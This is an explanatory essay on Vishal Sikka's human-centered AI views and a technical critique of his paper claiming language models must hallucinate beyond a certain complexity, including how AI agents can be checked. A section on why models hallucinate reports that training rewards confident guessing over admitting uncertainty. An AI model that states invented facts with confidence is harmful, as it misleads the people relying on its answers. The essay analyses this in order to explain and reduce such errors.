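# Vishal Sikka on human-centered AI, the limits of language models and keeping people in control

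## Who Vishal Sikka is and what Sikka means by human-centered AI

Vishal Sikka is a computer scientist and software executive who has worked on artificial intelligence since the late 1980s. Sikka ran technology at the German software company SAP, then led the Indian IT services company Infosys, and has since founded two companies that sell AI to large businesses. Sikka argues that AI is enormously useful, that the current kind is inherently unreliable, and that people should therefore keep control of it. Sikka calls this approach human-centered AI.

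### Career

Sikka earned a doctorate in AI at Stanford in 1997, with a thesis on fitting "specialist" AI techniques into general-purpose reasoning. John McCarthy, who named the field in the 1950s, headed the committee for Sikka's qualifying exam. *Vishal Sikka*, a profile on the website of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), credits Sikka with creating SAP HANA, a database that holds its data in memory for speed. Sikka sits on the institute's advisory council.

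Infosys hired Sikka in June 2014 and that August made Sikka its first chief executive who was not a founder. In 2015 the company gave about $3 million to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit and now the maker of ChatGPT. The money was a donation and bought no stake, as Sikka explained in Business Today's *What did he see?* (2026) and Lokmat Times' *Vishal Sikka clarifies 2015 proposed investment in OpenAI amid missed opportunity debate* (2026). Indian commentators have debated whether Infosys missed a fortune. Sikka's reasoning in 2015 was that a neural network had already beaten people at a standard image recognition test, and that Infosys would need an AI platform to build on. Sikka left in August 2017 after a public dispute with the founders, partly over corporate governance. Fortune India described the parting as bitter.

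Sikka started Vianai Systems in 2019 with $50 million in seed money, and the company raised another $140 million in 2021 in a round with SoftBank's second Vision Fund. Its early products helped companies deploy AI safely and work out what makes customers respond. More recently it has sold software that runs on top of language models and is meant to keep their answers correct. Sikka was still speaking as Vianai's chief executive in February 2026, but by June was co-founder and chief executive of Hang Ten Systems, which had raised a $32 million seed round, Channel Dive reported. Hang Ten uses AI to write, change and run custom software for large companies, including Siemens Energy.

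It is unclear what became of Vianai or whether Sikka still has a role there. Navin Chaddha's venture firm, Mayfield, led the Hang Ten round. In *Rebuilding Enterprise Software for the Agentic Era*, Chaddha (2026) discussed Sikka's years at SAP and Infosys but did not mention Vianai.

### The technology in question

Sikka's current arguments are mostly about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals. An LLM is trained on text and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A hallucination is a false or baseless statement that a model presents as fact. An agent is a language model that is given tools and a goal and acts with little or no human intervention. An agent can, for example, send a letter to a supplier and place the order, while a chatbot would only draft the letter.

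Sikka told Business Today's audience that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) is "inherently hallucinatory" because a model works by probabilities, choosing a likely next token each time. The probabilities alone do not prove this, since a probabilistic system can still be right nearly every time. In a 2025 paper, Vishal and Varin Sikka make a separate, mathematical argument for the claim.

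### Keeping the judgment with people

Sikka uses "human-centered AI" to mean AI designed to extend what people can do while leaving judgment and responsibility with them. In an interview with Fortune India in about 2022, Sikka said that AI is very good at amplifying human judgment, but that the idea that it can replace that judgment, or automate people out of business activities completely, "is wrong".

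The phrase "human-centered AI" combines the claims that people should keep making the judgments, that AI should amplify people more than it replaces them, and that far more people should learn to build and use it. A company could follow one of these without the others, for example by leaving every important decision to people while dismissing nine-tenths of its staff.

Sikka describes AI as a tool, not a friend. In the session that gave Business Today's *AI Is Just A Tool, Not A Friend* (2026) its title, Sikka also warned against relying blindly on AI's output, which leaves the thinking to the user.

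Sikka's reason for thinking the tool cannot take that over as well goes back to McCarthy, who used to say that a learning system should understand the reality behind the appearance. On this view, data are footprints. When someone looks at a product on a website and leaves without buying it, the company has a record of the clicks but doesn't know why the person left. A child learns language by acting in the world and seeing what happens, whereas a language model learns from the text that other people's activity has left behind. In a speech to the India AI Impact Summit, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Vishal Sikka* (2026), Sikka drew the same lesson from a Sanskrit hymn, the *Bhaja Govindam*. Sikka said that book knowledge does not help a person who faces death, because wisdom "comes from living, from doing, from being in the world."

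This argument about what AI can never do is weaker than it first looks. Sikka illustrates it with the discovery of binary stars, in which astronomers watched one star's path shift and inferred a companion they could not see. But the astronomers also had only footprints. They added a theory of gravity, and the example doesn't show that a program could not use one. AI's limits have also changed. In a 2018 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, Sikka complained that no digital assistant could say how tall the US president was when Barack Obama was born, although each had the separate facts. Current language models answer the question easily.

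The Fortune India interview conflates two positions. One is that AI cannot match human judgment, a claim that somebody has to recheck with every generation of models. The other is that a person should be responsible for the decision however good the models get. The second is a much stronger basis for human-centered AI.

Neither position rules out automation. Asked in 2018 about detecting fraud, Sikka said a system could assist senior people "whose judgment ultimately prevails" or take over the task, depending on how much risk the company would tolerate. Sikka objects to fully automating the business, with nobody left in the process to notice exceptions and make sense of them.

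Having a person approve each output would not satisfy Sikka either. A reviewer who had no part in choosing the problem and cannot see how the system works has little basis for judging its output. In a 2019 interview, also with Knowledge at Wharton, Sikka said that companies usually end up with AI systems so obtuse that no businessperson will ever look at them. Sikka's remedy was to have business people and subject experts build the system with the engineers, and to make its workings open to exploration. Sikka had earlier compared software with construction, where investigators can get a building's plans and find out what went wrong.

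In the summit speech, Sikka gave an example of how this is supposed to work. A main supplier to one of Sikka's customers, a home-goods distributor, had shut its factories in one country. The distributor spent a few days running simulated scenarios in Sikka's product, and its managers then decided to leave the country entirely. The customer told Sikka that such a decision would once have taken a year and a team of consultants. People framed the question and made the decision, and the software ran the simulations. However, this is a vendor's account of its own product, and Sikka did not say whether leaving turned out to be right.

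### One engineer in place of fifteen

The claim that AI should amplify people more than it replaces them gets its hardest test from Sikka's own favorite example. A friend from Stanford runs a large public online service. Fifteen "very world-class engineers" had built it over nine months. Recently the friend rebuilt the whole thing alone, in 14 days, with a generative AI coding tool. Sikka put the gain at more than 250 times, and the arithmetic bears that out:

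- The original took 15 people × 9 months × 30 days = 4,050 person-days.
- The rebuild took 1 person × 14 days = 14 person-days.
- The ratio is 4,050 ÷ 14, or roughly 290.

Counting only the original team's working days, at 21 a month, lowers the ratio from 290 to about 200, which is still huge. The 290 combines a drop in calendar time from about 270 days to 14, a factor of 19, with a reduction in the team from fifteen people to one, a factor of 15. This measure therefore doesn't distinguish between amplifying one engineer and doing without the other fourteen.

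It is also a single anecdote about an exceptional engineer. Sikka called the friend a genius and added that not everyone gets a gain of 250 times. The friend was also rebuilding an existing service, and so already knew what it had to do. Sikka likes to quote another of McCarthy's sayings, that articulating a problem is half its solution, and by that standard half the work was done before the friend started. Sikka gave no details on whether the new version was as reliable as the old one, or who would maintain it.

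In a later and more extreme example, Sikka recreated in less than an hour a system that had taken a team of up to 500 engineers two and a half years, according to Inshorts' *What took 500 engineers 2.5 'painful' years*. At 2,000 working hours a year, the team's work comes to as much as 2.5 million hours, compared with less than one for Sikka. A ratio that large suggests that the two efforts did not produce the same thing. By June 2026, Sikka also had a company to promote, and its offer depends on AI making custom software cheap.

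Still, if the 14-day story is accurate and weaker versions of it are becoming common, what does "amplify" mean for the other fourteen engineers? Business Today headlined the story *One Person, 14 Days, 15 Engineers Replaced* (2026), which is at least a fair reading. If the world wants the same amount of software as before, the fourteen have lost that work. Keeping all fifteen as busy as they were, at the new pace, would require demand for about 290 times as much software. Demand might grow a great deal. Sikka points to the tangled old systems inside large companies that nobody could afford to clean up, and to things that no one could build at all before. How far demand would grow is an empirical question, and Sikka offers no estimate.

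It is also unclear whom AI amplifies most. In the summit speech, the big gains went to "people who know what they are doing with AI". Two weeks earlier, Business Today's *AI disruption in software isn’t sudden, says former Infosys CEO Vishal Sikka* (2026) focused partly on less experienced employees, who can now handle technical tasks that used to be beyond them. Both effects may be real. Sikka describes AI as a "jagged frontier", strong at some tasks and weak at others, and says that it "empowers some people and transforms some domains far more than others." But the two effects have different consequences for wages and hiring, since a company that can get by with one genius will behave differently from one that can now use a hundred beginners.

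### The answer on jobs

Sikka does not deny that people will lose work. In 2018 Sikka predicted that within our children's lifetime machines would do any precisely stated task far better than people. The "human frontier" would then be finding the problem. In the same interview Sikka mentioned a friend who had 50,000 people in one part of a business and could do the work with a quarter of them. Sikka said the return on investment in such a case is clear, but also wanted companies to look beyond such savings.

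In February 2026, as Indian software shares fell on fears of AI, Sikka told CNBC-TV18 that the disruption to repetitive knowledge work was real but would take time to spread, Business Today reported. He said India has 1.7 million people in IT services, with "infinite" collective potential. The industry has to adapt faster than AI disrupts its existing work, he said, and "those who make that switch will survive." Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also said at a summit that month that businesses are slow to take up even advanced models, according to The Core.

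This answer is ambiguous because "those" could mean companies or people. An IT services company can make the switch very successfully by doing the same work with a quarter of the staff, as Sikka's friend proposed. The company would survive, but 37,500 people would need other jobs. Sikka says little about what anyone owes them.

*Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), from the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, similarly says that India's technology sector could lose or gain jobs by 2031, depending on choices made now. That supports Sikka's view that the outcome is open, but it also raises the question of who makes those choices. The think tank's expert council included executives from Infosys, Tech Mahindra and IBM, and in IANS's *Indian IT firms to remain focused on profits rather than jobs* a technology leader warned that such firms would put profits first. The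 news agency also noted reported plans at Oracle to cut 20,000 to 30,000 jobs. The stated purpose was to expand its AI data centers, so the cuts are not evidence that AI was already doing the work. They do show that people can lose their jobs because AI competes for the same money, even if it neither amplifies nor replaces anyone.

### A billion builders

Sikka's remedy for the people in between is education, the oldest and most consistent part of the program. In a 2016 graduation speech at the University of Queensland, which Scroll.in later reported, Sikka told students that in an age of automation they would need to keep learning "not only to keep up but, to live and thrive". The worry then was that too few people understood the technology. Citing research by the Chinese company Tencent, Sikka said in 2019 that the world had around 35 million programmers but only about 300,000 engineers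 who could build machine-learning applications, and perhaps 20,000 people who could explain how particular algorithms worked. Sikka wanted the number of people who can build such systems to grow into the tens of millions, and billions more to use basic AI in their own work.

Vianai was supposed to help with this. Sikka taught two university-level AI classes in 2018, one in California and one in China, and then began teaching master classes on AI techniques to some of Vianai's clients. These classes reached very few people compared with tens of millions, and Sikka conceded in 2019 that Vianai had not properly started its education work because the platform came first. Infosys set a larger precedent by training 150,000 people in design thinking, a method for working out what users need before building anything.

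At the 2026 summit, the target was "a billion entrepreneurs", a phrase Sikka credited to India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and had also used in 2018. Sikka had earlier described these entrepreneurs as a billion-plus computer-literate people who can work with AI systems, or even build them, and who can turn from "making a living to making a life", so the phrase does not refer only to founders of companies. Sikka also worries about how few people can create the most advanced models. In Motilal Oswal's *India needs homegrown AI foundational models, says Vishal Sikka* (2026), Sikka put their number at 25,000 worldwide and urged India to build models of its own.

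Coding tools like the one in the 14-day story have changed what this education would have to teach. Someone who cannot program can now get working software by describing it, which brings the tens of millions of builders much closer than they were in 2019. In 2018, when large technology companies were automating parts of machine learning, Sikka had already seen that tools that make AI easier to use can also make it more opaque to its users. Having a billion people who can produce software would meet the target, but it would not serve the target's purpose if they did not understand what they produced.

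The skills Sikka recommends have changed to match. Finding and stating the problem still comes first, along with the imagination "to see what is not there". Sikka now adds knowing AI's limitations and how to get around them. Education alone seems unlikely to achieve as much as Sikka expects, given Sikka's own remark in 2018 about how many people with engineering degrees were driving cabs in Bangalore. But the advice to learn AI's limitations does follow from the rest of Sikka's position, because people can keep making the judgments only if they know where the tool is likely to fail, and Sikka believes that some of those failures are permanent.

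## The argument that language models must fail beyond a certain complexity

Sikka's case that some failures are permanent rests on *Hallucination Stations*, a six-page paper from July 2025. In it, Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka (2025) argue that a language model does a limited amount of computation on any prompt, that some tasks need more, and that the model must therefore get those tasks wrong. The core of the argument is true, but it does not prove their theorem.

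### Big-O notation

Computer scientists describe the difficulty of a task by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. They write O(n²) for an algorithm whose number of steps stays below some constant multiple of n² once n is large. Doubling the input multiplies that limit by four. For O(n³), doubling the input multiplies the limit by eight, and for O(2ⁿ), each extra item doubles the limit.

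The notation ignores constant factors, so it describes how the number of steps grows, not how many there are. It also gives only an upper bound. Adding up n numbers takes about n steps, so saying that the task takes O(n³) time is correct but unhelpful.

### From a fixed budget to a theorem

The Sikkas' argument has four steps:

1. A language model turns each of the N tokens it reads into a vector, a list of d numbers, and compares the tokens with one another. This takes about N²·d operations, whatever the prompt says.
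2. Some tasks that a prompt can describe need more operations than that.
3. Such tasks must exist because of the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Given sufficiently more time, a computer can solve some yes-or-no problems that no program can solve within the original limit.
4. So if a prompt of length N contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, with n smaller than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response."

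One of the paper's examples is listing every string of k tokens drawn from a set of n tokens, which means writing n^k strings. Another is multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the schoolbook method, which takes n³ multiplications. A corollary extends the claim to models that check other models' work.

The Sikkas use "hallucinate" unusually broadly, counting a response as a hallucination if the model did not properly carry out the computation, even when the answer is correct by accident. If someone asks how many 20-token strings can be made from two tokens, and a model recalls from its training data that 2^20 is 1,048,576, its correct answer could still be a hallucination. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that anyone will see a wrong answer, and checking answers alone could not refute it.

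A model might also reply that the list is too long to write out. This reply would leave the task undone without stating anything false, and the proof does not rule it out.

### The cost of one token

To show that the amount of work is fixed, the Sikkas ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on prompts of 17 tokens. Every prompt took exactly 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations, whether it was a question about renewable energy or an algebra puzzle. This supports the idea that the content makes no difference, but the count doesn't fit the formula N²·d. The model's vectors have 3,072 numbers, so the formula gives 17² × 3,072, or about 0.9 million operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of what they measured.

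Nearly all the computation comes from using the model's parameters, the roughly 3.21 billion numbers that training adjusts. The model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so 17 tokens take about 2 × 3.21 billion × 17, or 109 billion, operations, which matches the measurement. This cost grows in proportion to N, not N². The Sikkas mention a term of this kind, N·d², but drop it because they expect N to be much larger than d, although N was 17 in their own measurement.

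This error alone would not refute the argument, because a fixed budget stays fixed even if the formula for it is wrong. The more serious problem is that 109 billion operations covers only one forward pass, the computation that produces the next token. The model then adds that token to the text and runs again, so the total depends on how much it writes. Each further token takes this model at least another 6.4 billion operations, and an answer of 1,000 tokens adds more than 6 trillion.

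Hillel Wayne, a software engineer and writer, raised this objection on the forum Lobsters. A processor does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle, but it can sort a list because it runs for many cycles. By the Sikkas' reasoning, it never could. Wayne added that, over enough predictions, a model can solve any problem a computer can solve. That would require unlimited room for intermediate text, which no real model has, but real computers have limited memory too.

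A single forward pass does have a limit, but it has more to do with the order of the operations than their number. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers, each handling all the tokens in parallel. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, compare this to a circuit of limited depth. Circuits like this are poorly suited to tasks in which each step depends on the one before, such as following a chain of links through a network.

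Writing things down gets around this. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what an idealized transformer can do if it may write intermediate tokens before it answers an input of length n:

- If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of n, the transformer gains little.
- If the number is proportional to n, it can simulate any finite-state machine, a simple device that reads its input once and keeps track of a fixed number of states. Under standard conjectures, it cannot do this without the intermediate tokens.
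- If the number is polynomial (n raised to some fixed power), it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

In their proof, the transformer uses one intermediate token for each step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A task that takes the machine n³ steps therefore takes the transformer about n³ tokens. With that many tokens, it can perform O(n³) tasks, the level at which failure begins according to the Sikkas' theorem. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) contains the related result that transformers with polynomially many intermediate steps can compute anything that a circuit of polynomial size can.

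These results describe what some setting of the parameters could do, and training may not find that setting. The number of tokens also matters. n³ is a thousand tokens when n = 10, but a billion when n = 1,000. Merrill and Sabharwal thought running a polynomial number of passes with a large model was "likely intractable in practice".

### Reasoning models and the Towers of Hanoi

The Sikkas anticipated part of this objection. They asked whether reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, escape the limit. They didn't believe so, but left a rigorous analysis to later work.

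They argued first that reasoning models still use the same basic operation, and that a single step of reasoning may need more computation than one pass can supply. But a model can divide a hard step into easier ones, as in the Turing machine proof. They also argued that reasoning models can write far fewer tokens than many complex tasks would need. This argument is better, and for some tasks it is plainly right. But developers can raise the limit on tokens, and by making this argument they concede that more tokens would help.

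They cited a study from Apple as evidence. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. In the Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers analyzed 25 attempts per model at each size, and let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 write up to 64,000 tokens.

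Accuracy fell gradually as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to near zero. With eight or more disks, almost all the solutions Claude considered in its reasoning were wrong. Giving models the algorithm did not prevent the collapse. Near the point of collapse, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

That last finding undercuts the Sikkas' use of the study. Eight disks require 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at ten tokens a move, and the limit was 64,000. The models failed well before they ran out of tokens to compute with, so something else caused the failure.

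Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. Another of the puzzles, River Crossing, has no solution with six or more pairs of travelers and a boat for three, yet the Apple team scored models as failing those cases. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examined both puzzles, also noted the unsolvable cases. Lawsen suggested that the models were cutting long lists of moves short on the Towers of Hanoi. When Lawsen asked instead for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. Writing a program is a different skill from carrying out its steps, but anyone who wanted the puzzle solved would prefer the program.

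Later the same year, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) at Cognizant, an IT services company, had language models carry out the moves themselves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they gave each move to a separate agent with only the information it needed. They sampled answers until one led every other by a set number of votes, and discarded responses with warning signs such as bad formatting. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake.

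Voting makes this possible. If a model is right with probability p on each try, and all its errors fall on the same wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). Without voting, a model that is right 99% of the time would usually fail within a few hundred moves. With k = 4, it makes about one error in 96 million votes, which leaves roughly a 1% chance of any error in a million moves. This relies on the errors being independent and on somebody having already divided the task into small steps. Many business tasks aren't already divided this way. The Sikkas had already accepted that several models working together can do more than a single model can.

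The Apple results describe models from early 2025. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who has an obvious interest in the matter, called the results wrong and attributed them to a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University and a critic of loose talk about machine reasoning, agreed that newer models appear to go further, but thought that most of the time they probably have not learned the underlying algorithm. If Kambhampati is right, newer models may still fail on long enough puzzles, but because of how they learn rather than a shortage of operations.

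### Which tasks are too hard?

The theorem would be false as stated even for a model that had to answer in one forward pass, with a budget of exactly N²·d operations. A task that needs n³ steps takes 1,000 steps when n = 10, but a prompt of N = 100 tokens with d = 3,072 gives the model a budget of about 31 million. Requiring n to be smaller than N makes the theorem harder to defend, because a longer prompt means a larger budget.

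The claim can still hold for very large inputs. If the prompt length N is c times n, then n³ exceeds N²·d once n is greater than c²·d. With c = 10, as in the example, n would have to exceed 307,200, which means a prompt of more than 3 million tokens. The Sikkas cite context windows (the amount of text a model can take in) of 1 million tokens or higher. If the prompt is barely longer than n, then n only has to exceed about 3,072.

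O(n³) is an upper bound, so "complexity O(n³) or higher" does not pick out hard tasks. Presumably the Sikkas mean tasks that need at least on the order of n³ steps. Proving that a particular task needs that many is usually very difficult, and the time-hierarchy theorem doesn't prove it for any of their examples, such as multiplying matrices or planning delivery routes. Its standard proof instead constructs a special problem by running each fast program on a chosen input and reversing its answer, so that every fast program gets at least one case wrong.

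Matrix multiplication is a poor example. Two n-by-n matrices have 2n² entries, and writing them out takes at least one token per entry. N² is then at least 4n⁴, which is more than the n³ multiplications the schoolbook method takes. For 100-by-100 matrices, N² alone is at least 400 million, compared with a million multiplications. A model with enough operations could still use them incorrectly and get the product wrong. The Sikkas place the point of failure where the matrices' dimensions exceed the model's vocabulary, the set of tokens it uses, but their formula doesn't include vocabulary size.

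Nor does the task need n³ steps. That is the cost of the schoolbook method, and mathematicians have known faster ones for decades.

The token example mixes a hard task with an easy one. Listing all n^k strings takes at least n^k steps, because each string has to appear in the answer. But the Sikkas add that a model cannot correctly give the number of strings either, and that only requires calculating n^k, which takes a few multiplications for modest values of k.

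The argument is still right that any fixed budget of computation leaves some tasks out of reach. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves a precise version of this for transformers that write intermediate steps. For any reasonable budget of at least n steps, raising the budget to a power even slightly above 1 lets these transformers solve problems they could not solve before.

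But this is true of every computer, as Hartmanis and Stearns had shown by 1965. It is also true of people, who can carry out far fewer steps. Two tokens can form about 10³⁰ strings of length 100, too many for anyone to list. So the surviving claim gives no reason to prefer a person to a model for a long computation, although it is a good reason to ask how much computation a task needs before assigning it to either. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing whom the Sikkas thank for advice and criticism, told Wired that they had posed the argument well enough to get comments from real theorists of computation, which is fair but does not endorse the proof.

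### Better-grounded accounts of hallucination

Other researchers have found limits more specific to language models, or explanations that better fit their everyday mistakes. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) studied function composition, which means applying one lookup to the result of another, such as finding the birthday of someone's father. They proved that a single transformer layer cannot do this reliably when the number of possible people is large enough, and showed that models of the time already failed on quite small cases.

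Sikka's 2018 question about the president's height when Barack Obama was born has this form. Current models have many layers and can write down the president's name before looking up the height, which may be why they can now answer the question. The proof still holds for a single layer, but it doesn't settle what a whole model can do.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, aim for a much more general result. They define a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and that of a "ground truth" function, which gives the one correct answer to every input. They then list all possible models and inputs, and construct a ground truth function that differs from the first model's answer on the first input, from the second model's on the second, and so on, so that every model is wrong on at least one input. A refinement makes each model wrong on infinitely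 many inputs, regardless of its design, training data or prompting.

The proof is sound, but its correct answers are defined only to contradict the models, and the same construction would defeat any computer program. A model could also fail on infinitely many prompts and still rarely fail in use, because infinitely many possible prompts are longer than a billion words and hardly anyone will ever send one. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that a suitable training method can push the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired, given enough good data and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs will be. Their result and that of Xu and colleagues are both true, but neither gives the error rate of any actual model, which has to be measured.

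The most useful explanation for ordinary mistakes came from OpenAI in 2025, when Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing reward confident guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so a model that always guesses will score best. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and the model would do better to abstain.

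This explains a kind of hallucination that the Sikkas' argument does not. Stating a stranger's birthday takes almost no computation. A model that invents one lacks the fact, and more computing power would not supply it. Kalai and colleagues proposed changing the main tests to penalize wrong guesses more than answers of "I don't know."

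## Whether AI agents can be checked, and by whom

A corollary of the Sikkas' theorem is that a company cannot, in general, rely on one AI agent to check another's work. Both agents run on language models, so both can do only a limited amount of computation. The Sikkas argue that checking a hard task takes at least as much computation as doing it, and often more.

This is true of some tasks and false of others, including one of the Sikkas' own examples.

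### The shortest route through 20 cities

Their main example is the traveling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits each of n cities once, given the distances between them. The starting point and direction don't matter, so there are (n − 1)!/2 different routes. For 20 cities that is 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. If the first agent presents its route as the shortest, a second agent working by brute force would have to compare it with all the others. For 20 cities, this would take almost two years for a computer examining a billion routes a second and about two billion years for a person examining one a second.

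Much of what a delivery company needs to know about a route is easy to check. A checker can confirm that the route is valid by making sure every city appears once, and that it is shorter than 1,000 kilometers by adding 20 numbers. Only the claim that no shorter route exists is hard to confirm.

Even that claim doesn't require brute force, because Michael Held and Richard Karp published a better method in 1962. Suppose a trip starts in city A and reaches D after visiting B and C in either order. Only the shorter of those two routes can be part of the shortest full trip, so the method discards the longer one. It does this for every set of cities and every last stop, building the answers for large sets from those for smaller ones. The work for n cities grows as n²·2ⁿ. For 20 cities that is about 4 × 10⁸ steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds.

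The Sikkas' own formula would allow a language model more operations than Held–Karp needs. The prompt has to give 190 distances, which might take 1,000 tokens. With vectors of 3,072 numbers, N²·d is about 3 billion, seven times the number of operations in Held–Karp. The example therefore does not exceed the limit it is supposed to illustrate, although a model might not find the shortest route in one forward pass.

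The Sikkas are right that the computation soon becomes unmanageable as the number of cities grows. For 60 cities, n²·2ⁿ is about 4 × 10²¹ steps, which would take more than 100,000 years at a billion steps a second, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In practice, route planners often settle for a lower bound on the length of the best route. If a program can prove that no route is shorter than 1,000 kilometers, then a route of 1,020 kilometers is at most 2% longer than the best one. The Sikkas' example rules this out by assuming a checker that works "without leveraging precomputed bounds, heuristics, or other approximations".

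The example also does not show that checking a solution is harder than finding it. Anyone who can find the shortest route can compare its length with the proposed route's, so checking takes about as much work as solving the problem again. Checking looks harder only if the first agent did something easier than finding the shortest route, such as guessing a good one.

Software is a better example for the Sikkas' argument. A program can be easy to write but very hard to verify for every situation that might arise. They point out that the number of possible states of a system grows exponentially with the number of components. Thirty on/off switches have about a billion possible settings, and each additional switch doubles that number. Verification tools can often avoid checking every state, but not always.

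### Checking a matrix product

The Sikkas also use matrix multiplication as an example of a hard task, and here checking is much cheaper than doing. Suppose an agent has multiplied two n-by-n matrices, A and B, and returned C. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick test in the 1970s:

1. Choose a column r of n random zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r and see whether the two answers match.

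The two answers always match if C is right, but match at most half the time if C is wrong. If an entry in C is wrong, switching the random digit that multiplies it between 0 and 1 changes the two answers by different amounts, so they cannot match for both values of the digit.

Each round takes about 3n² multiplications, while the schoolbook method of computing the product takes n³. A wrong product has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method.

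The corollary relies on the claim that verifying a task of complexity O(n³) would itself "in general require at least O(n³)" time. Freivalds' test is a direct counterexample if the task is schoolbook multiplication, because it needs only about n² operations a round. The test would keep its advantage over faster ways of multiplying. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI in November 2026, that multiplying large matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. By that result, a round of the test takes fewer operations than any possible method of multiplying the matrices, if they are large enough.

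A weaker corollary is true: some results take more computation to check than a given language model can do. Like the theorem, this also applies to every computer and person, so a company deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how much computation it takes to check its particular task.

### What to build around a model

Sikka's position is more moderate than the corollary suggests. Sikka did tell Wired in January 2026 that "there is no way they can be reliable", and agreed that people should forget about agents running nuclear power plants. Landymore repeated both remarks in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, a headline much stronger than the argument. But Landymore also quoted Sikka as saying that the limit applies to a "pure LLM", and that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations."

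Sikka discussed "companion bots" with The Register as a possible form for those components, but the term could mean several things that differ in important ways.

One possible checker is a second language model. This is the second agent in the corollary, so if the corollary held as stated, the remedy would fail for hard tasks by the Sikkas' own argument. It can work because many checks are easier than the Sikkas allow, and because a checker can work through a long answer in small pieces. The bigger problem is that two models may make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model is wrong 10% of the time. A second model that catches nine errors in ten would leave 1% of the answers wrong and undetected. If it was trained on similar text, tends to make the same errors and catches only two in ten, it would leave 8%. Adding a third model of the same kind might not help much.

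A language model can also be paired with a conventional program, which can run Held–Karp or check that an invoice adds up without using any of the model's operations. An agent can also write and run such a program. The corollary doesn't cover this, because the Sikkas count only the language model's operations. A program can still contain mistakes, and it checks only what somebody thought to specify.

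The Sikkas mention "augmenting or constraining LLMs with rigorous approaches" and cite AlphaGeometry2, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry. A language model suggests constructions, such as an extra point or line, and a separate program uses fixed rules to work out what follows. A bad suggestion from the model doesn't make the final proof wrong.

Proof checkers take external checking furthest. In the Wired article, Tudor Achim of the AI company Harmonic described using the proof checker Lean to check a model's output. The model writes its argument in Lean's formal language, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows, however unreliable the model was in finding it. This approach is compatible with Sikka's because both put the check outside the language model.

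Lean can check a proof of the statement it receives, but someone still has to make sure that the statement is the right one. Experts can do this for a theorem because they can read the statement even if the proof is enormous, but it is much harder for ordinary requests. Sikka has used booking a ticket as an example of an action whose meaning matters to the user. A program can confirm that the airport, date and price match the request. But suppose the traveler is going to a wedding and the flight lands an hour after the ceremony. The booking passes every check but is useless because nobody wrote down the purpose of the trip.

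A person is the best checker for this kind of mistake. A second model with access to the traveler's calendar and messages might also catch it, but the traveler is the one who knows whether missing the ceremony matters. People are much worse at checking thousands of routine calculations, so it would be sensible to leave the arithmetic to programs and ask the traveler about the wedding. This fits Sikka's wish to keep judgment with people better than having someone approve every output.

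### Vianai's layer above the models

Vianai, the company Sikka ran until recently, sells a version of this remedy. A promotional profile by YesPress describes hila as a platform for "trustworthy enterprise AI" and veryLLM as an open-source toolkit meant to reduce hallucination. Vianai places both between a language model and the people using its answers.

Such a layer will probably help. If a manager asks for last quarter's sales, software can turn the question into a database query and return the stored figure, so the model doesn't have to produce the number from memory. A toolkit can also compare each sentence of an answer with a trusted document. But the answer can still be wrong if the model misreads the question and queries the wrong column, or if the trusted document is out of date.

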